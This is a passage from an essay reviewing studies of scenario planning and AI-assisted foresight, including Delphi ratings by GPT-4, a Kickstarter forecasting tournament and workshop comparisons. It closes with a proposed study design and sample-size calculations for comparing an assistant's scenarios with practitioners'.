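Plausibility is the easiest of these to misunderstand. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, describe it as a central criterion and ask how it differs from probability, consistency and desirability. A rater who calls the nurse's happy story plausible could mean that it might happen, that it probably will, that its events fit together or that it would be desirable. A rating form should have a separate question for each meaning.

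Creativity is the criterion that depends most on the rater's taste. A branch in which the nurse's new hospital moves onto a ship would be original but wouldn't help her decide. Researchers could make the rating less arbitrary by asking her beforehand which futures she has considered, then counting the branches that are new to her and could change her choice.

### Hundreds of scenarios about one pandemic

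Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, assessed the process and content of 213 scenarios from the first wave of the pandemic. In their view, a good process includes the people affected, follows a structured method that others could repeat, and updates the scenarios as events unfold. Good content covers several futures, how political, economic, social and other forces interact, and what the people affected could do.

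The process behind most of the scenarios was poor. Consultants, journalists and other outsiders wrote 77% of them without involving the organisations or communities concerned. Only five publications, containing 25 scenarios, involved decision-makers at any point. Five organisations revisited their scenarios before the first wave ended, but one of them, the consulting firm PwC, updated its data and repeated both scenarios word for word.

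The sample may make the profession look worse than it is, because consultancies publish scenarios to win business while many companies keep theirs private. Crawford and Wright also couldn't find out what effect the scenarios had, so their review doesn't show that a better process leads to better decisions.

An assistant has one advantage over the people who wrote most of these scenarios, because it is talking with the person making the decision. It can ask the nurse about her savings, and she can come back in March with news about her partner's interview. It repeats the outsiders' mistake if it doesn't ask and sends her three scenarios that would suit anyone moving to Bristol.

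### What experts think of AI's futures

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts rates and comments on the same material over several rounds, usually to reach a consensus. *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, by Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, builds on a 2021 Delphi study about the office of the future. Its 20 experts, including futurologists, architects and science-fiction authors, rated how likely 23 scenarios were over the next 10 to 15 years. In one scenario, people held team meetings in self-driving cars on the way to work. In 2023 the researchers had GPT-4 rate the same scenarios while playing 20 experts with the same specialties.

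| | Human experts | GPT-4 as the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely) | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Average distance of a scenario's mean rating from neutral | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Spread of ratings for the same scenario (standard deviation) | 1.13 | 0.47 |
| Number of "very unlikely" ratings | 41 | 1 |
| Average length of comments | 12 words | 35 words |

GPT-4's average ratings roughly followed the panel's, with a correlation of 0.64 across the scenarios. But its 20 simulated experts mostly gave the same opinion. They disagreed with one another much less than the real experts did, and disagreement is part of what makes a panel useful.

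Mueller and colleagues attribute GPT-4's high ratings to a tendency to avoid harsh feedback. GPT-4 may instead have been more easily convinced by the scenarios than the experts were, which would be a worse fault in an assistant that has to judge its own scenarios. The ratings can't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also tried to imitate individual panel members by giving GPT-4 their names and job details, but the correlation between the experts' ratings and those of their imitations was only 0.11. The experts wrote shorter comments than GPT-4 but raised new questions and sometimes challenged a scenario's premise, while GPT-4 mostly justified its ratings.

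GPT-4 then wrote 30 variations on ten of the scenarios. At least one of two researchers rated ten of the variations very innovative, but both gave that rating to only two, which shows how much creativity scores depend on the rater.

The panel's and GPT-4's answers were opinions about offices in the early 2030s, so none of these results measures accuracy. GPT-4's answers could turn out to be right where they differ from the panel's.

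*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) tested whether experts could tell scenarios written by AI from those written by people. The models are too old for the results to be strong evidence about current assistants. Kozachek collected scenarios from 238 reports and condensed them to about a sentence each, then had the models write similar sentences about Europe between 2030 and 2050. In a survey, 42 experts in foresight, AI and language technology judged a sample of the sentences without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

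The experts did worse than guessing on the human scenarios. On average, about 11 experts classified a human scenario as human, and 21 classified it as machine-generated. About 19 classified a GPT-4 scenario as human. Condensing a report to one sentence removes most of the practitioner's reasoning and may have made the human scenarios sound mechanical, so these results don't mean that GPT-4's scenarios were better.

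The models also barely adapted their scenarios to different time horizons. When asked about ecology in Europe, GPT-3.5 gave the same sentence about hydrogen for 2030, 2040 and 2050, and GPT-4 changed little more than the wording. Readers can test a current assistant by asking what the nurse's life in Bristol might be like after one year and after five. If only the date changes, the answer leaves out how four more years would affect her savings or her career.

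### Planning with and without AI

In a study published in the journal *Futures* in July 2026, René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt compared two rounds of a regular search for important trends at Siemens Professional Education, the company's training arm. People did all the work in 2023, and in 2025 they used generative AI for much of the reading and drafting.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
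| Outside reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Time to draft a profile of one trend | About 3.5 hours | About 1.25 hours |
| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |

The whole process took as long as before because it follows the company's annual planning calendar. Staff rated AI's value at 4.2 out of 5 for scanning reports but 1.9 for deciding what the exercise should cover, where they hadn't used it. They found it harder to set priorities with a longer list. They accepted AI's suggestions as legitimate only after experts had debated them.

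These figures describe AI under close supervision. People chose every source before a model read it, and the team asked 57 experts to challenge AI's early ideas for initiatives. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed over the two years. The counts don't show whether the extra initiatives are worth doing, so eight may not be better than four.

*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared four-hour scenario workshops at three Taiwanese firms. Ten managers at one firm used whiteboards and sticky notes, and 22 managers at the other two used a tool built on Google's Gemini. The groups with AI listed an average of 25.5 outside forces and 12.5 strategic options, while the group without it listed 14 and 7. Every group finished with three scenarios.

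The comparison group had only one firm, so the differences could easily come from the firms instead of the tool. Neither gap in the lists was statistically significant. Managers with AI were more satisfied with the insights, but nobody outside the workshops judged the quality of those insights. Managers in both kinds of workshop also described themselves afterwards as deciding more by intuition and less by reasoning. The drop in reasoning was smaller with AI, which might be useful if it holds up in a larger study.

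In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues worked with ten managers from a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden. Two groups of managers each chose a direction for several trends in recycling, such as whether energy would be cheap. A facilitator turned the choices into prompts, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote a scenario for each group. The six managers who answered a survey afterwards tended to agree that taking part had made the scenarios feel like their own, and that ChatGPT had added value. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the survey can't show how much of this was due to ChatGPT.

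The two scenarios are more informative than the survey. Both prompts mixed convenient and inconvenient trends and assumed that people would recycle as much as possible. ChatGPT turned one into a mostly hopeful future and the other into a gloomy one in which recycling had become less efficient. Two texts from an old model are weak evidence, but they show how an assistant can produce a one-sided scenario even when the user supplies a mix of good and bad developments.

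ChatGPT also presented at least one trend as good when some managers considered it bad, and this started a discussion. An assistant can start a similar discussion with a single user by asking whether she would welcome a result before describing it as a benefit.

### A contest scored on outcomes

The venture tournament by Csaszar and colleagues provides firmer evidence because it scored predictions against what happened. The tournament used 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Each model read summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It judged every possible pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons.

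The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, using paper copies and no outside technology. The researchers filed everyone's predictions in a public archive before the results were known. The last column of the table shows how much money each contestant's five highest-ranked projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

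| | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by top five picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

Gemini clearly beat the managers' overall ranking. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since the difference in correlation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The researchers also chose the best of about 20 models after seeing the results, which inflates the winner's result. In a second round with 26 projects, the correlations were somewhat lower, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5 were again among the strongest. GPT-5 wrote the summaries that both the models and the people used, which may have favored the models.

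The managers ranked the projects poorly overall but were good at spotting the few that raised the most. A test of scenarios shouldn't rely only on an average score either, because an assistant might forecast most signposts well but miss the one event that would ruin the nurse's plan.

Combining human and machine judgement didn't help here. When the researchers merged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation was 0.67, lower than for Gemini's ranking alone. But they didn't let the investor and Gemini discuss their reasons, which a practitioner and an assistant would do.

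We can't tell from the tournament whether models write better scenarios than practitioners do. The human contestants were managers and investors who compared existing projects instead of imagining futures, and the results arrived within weeks. But its method is worth copying, because everyone had the same information and nobody could change a prediction afterwards.

### Why practitioners are an imperfect standard

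Practitioners seldom put probabilities on their scenarios, so few have a record to compare with a model's. Their methods have also had little testing. *Assessing the influence of individual creativity, perceptions of group decision-making* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2023) describes a "distinct lack of empirical research" on scenario planning. Testing is possible, though, and *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on a change to one common method.

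Many practitioners would object to comparing written scenarios. The OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, in which two foresight specialists explain how they wrote scenarios with AI, states that "Scenarios on their own have no value". They care about what people learn from the scenarios and decide afterwards.

Planners can find assumptions to challenge by talking with the client. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues start by finding the client's "ghost scenario", the future that the current strategy takes for granted. At the Finnish food company Fazer, interviews with senior managers produced 15 such assumptions, and the planners chose a few to challenge. The managers had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, but one scenario made them consider what would happen to the company if its crops failed.

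An assistant can look for a ghost scenario too. If the nurse asks only about rents and commuting, she may be assuming her partner will come with her. The assistant could write, "You seem to assume you'll both move. Would you still go if the transfer fell through?" A practitioner who can hear her hesitate may find the assumption sooner, but none of the studies here tested this.

Some practitioners' habits would make an assistant worse under the proposed rule. In the Oxford method that Ramirez and colleagues use, a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". Fazer's team asked a language model to make its descriptions "more captivating", and the insurer Unum had AI make three-minute videos of life in 2040. These habits can help a management team that will spend weeks questioning the scenarios, but they might lead someone who has to sign a lease on Friday to accept a scenario without questioning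 it.

The article also estimates that AI halved the time needed to write up the scenarios at Fazer and cut it by 40% at Unum. Two of its four authors work for those companies.

Practitioners' opinions of AI need similar caution. The World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight* draws on 167 experts in 55 countries, who valued AI mainly for saving time. Many doubted that its content was trustworthy or that it could look beyond existing knowledge. In *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, Spaniol and Rowland (2023) expected ChatGPT to supply raw material for scenarios without replacing the people who write them. That view was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it needs testing again because the best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals.

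### A fairer test

A better comparison would use real decisions and give every author the same chance to understand the person making them. Researchers could run it like this:

1. Recruit people who will make an important choice within three months, such as whether to take a job or sign a lease, and who haven't decided yet. Leave out anyone in a crisis. Interview each person, and write a short case file.
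2. Have four authors answer each case: an assistant with its default behaviour, the same assistant under the proposed rule, a practitioner, and a different practitioner working with the assistant under the rule.
3. Give all four the same file and the same access to the web. Let each ask up to ten more questions, which the interviewer answers on the person's behalf.
4. Limit every answer to 500 words in the same plain format.
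5. Send the person one of the four answers, chosen at random, and let them discuss it with its author in a typed chat for half an hour.
6. Show raters two of the answers at a time, in random order and without the authors' names, and ask which would help this person more.

The interviewer answers the questions so that four sets of them don't influence the person. The length limit matters because people can trust longer explanations more even when they are no more accurate. The limit changes the default assistant's behaviour, so the researchers should also keep the answer it gives without one.

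The raters should include practitioners, forecasters and people who have already faced a similar choice, such as nurses who have moved for work. A panel of only practitioners might mark an answer down for including odds. The researchers should also ask the raters to guess which answers came from a machine. If the raters usually guess correctly, their preferences may reflect their opinion of AI.

Besides collecting the raters' choices, the study could test the authors' forecasts. For each decision, an independent forecaster could write five questions with dates, such as "Will the partner have a transfer interview by 1 March?", because authors who wrote their own could choose easy ones. All four authors would give probabilities on a form that the person making the decision doesn't see, and the researchers would calculate Brier scores once the outcomes are known. A question that applies only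 if the nurse moves should be scored only if she does.

To test coherence, the researchers could ask each author for the probability of a whole scenario and, on another day, the probability of each part. They could also ask the raters how likely each scenario seems and compare their answers with the author's probability.

Two trained people could then grade each answer with the same rubric a developer would use in training. The researchers should report how often the two agreed, and treat items on which they often disagreed as matters of taste.

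Six and twelve months later, the researchers would ask what the person chose, what they did to prepare, and whether anything important happened that the answer had left out. They should judge the choice by the person's priorities and by what anyone could have known at the time, not only by how it turned out.

### How many decisions would it take?

Suppose raters really prefer the assistant under the rule to the practitioner 60% of the time. A small test could easily miss this, or find a preference where none exists. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance (called 80% power) of finding one that is real. The number of paired judgments they need is:

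n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 194 judgments, the assistant would have to win at least 111, or about 57%, for a significant result. Detecting a 70% preference would take about 47 judgments, and detecting a 55% preference would take about 780.

The 194 judgments have to be independent. Ten people comparing the same two answers about the nurse mostly provide information about those two answers, so the test needs about 194 different decisions. Answers by the same practitioner may also resemble one another. Suppose 20 practitioners write roughly ten answers each, and the results for answers by the same practitioner have a correlation of 0.05. The number of decisions needed then rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 281.

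Four authors make six pairs. If the researchers tested all six at the 5% level, they would have about a one in four chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests were independent and no real differences existed. They should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. Comparing the assistant under the rule with the practitioner is the obvious choice, since the other pairs mainly help explain that result.

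The comparison would mainly require practitioners' time. For 194 decisions, they would have to write 388 answers, half of them with the assistant's help. At half a day each, that is 194 working days, not counting the interviews and chats.

The forecasts would provide more data, since five questions about each of 194 decisions make 970 forecasts per author. If the difference between two authors' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an average difference of 0.02 would take about (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 441 independent questions, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Five questions about one person aren't fully independent, but 970 would probably be enough.

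The follow-up would be much weaker, because each person receives only one answer. Splitting 194 people four ways leaves about 48 in each group. If 60% of one group and 70% of another would make the same choice again, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. They could afford that for the two assistants, whose answers cost little, but probably not for the practitioners. They would also need a group that received no answer to find out whether any of the four kinds of answer had helped.

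The measures may well disagree. For example, raters might prefer the practitioner's answers even though the assistant's forecasts were more accurate. A developer could then train the assistant to ask the practitioner's questions but keep its own probability estimates. If the practitioner working with the assistant did worse than the assistant alone, as the merged ranking did in the tournament, the researchers could read the chats to see which of the assistant's suggestions the practitioner rejected.
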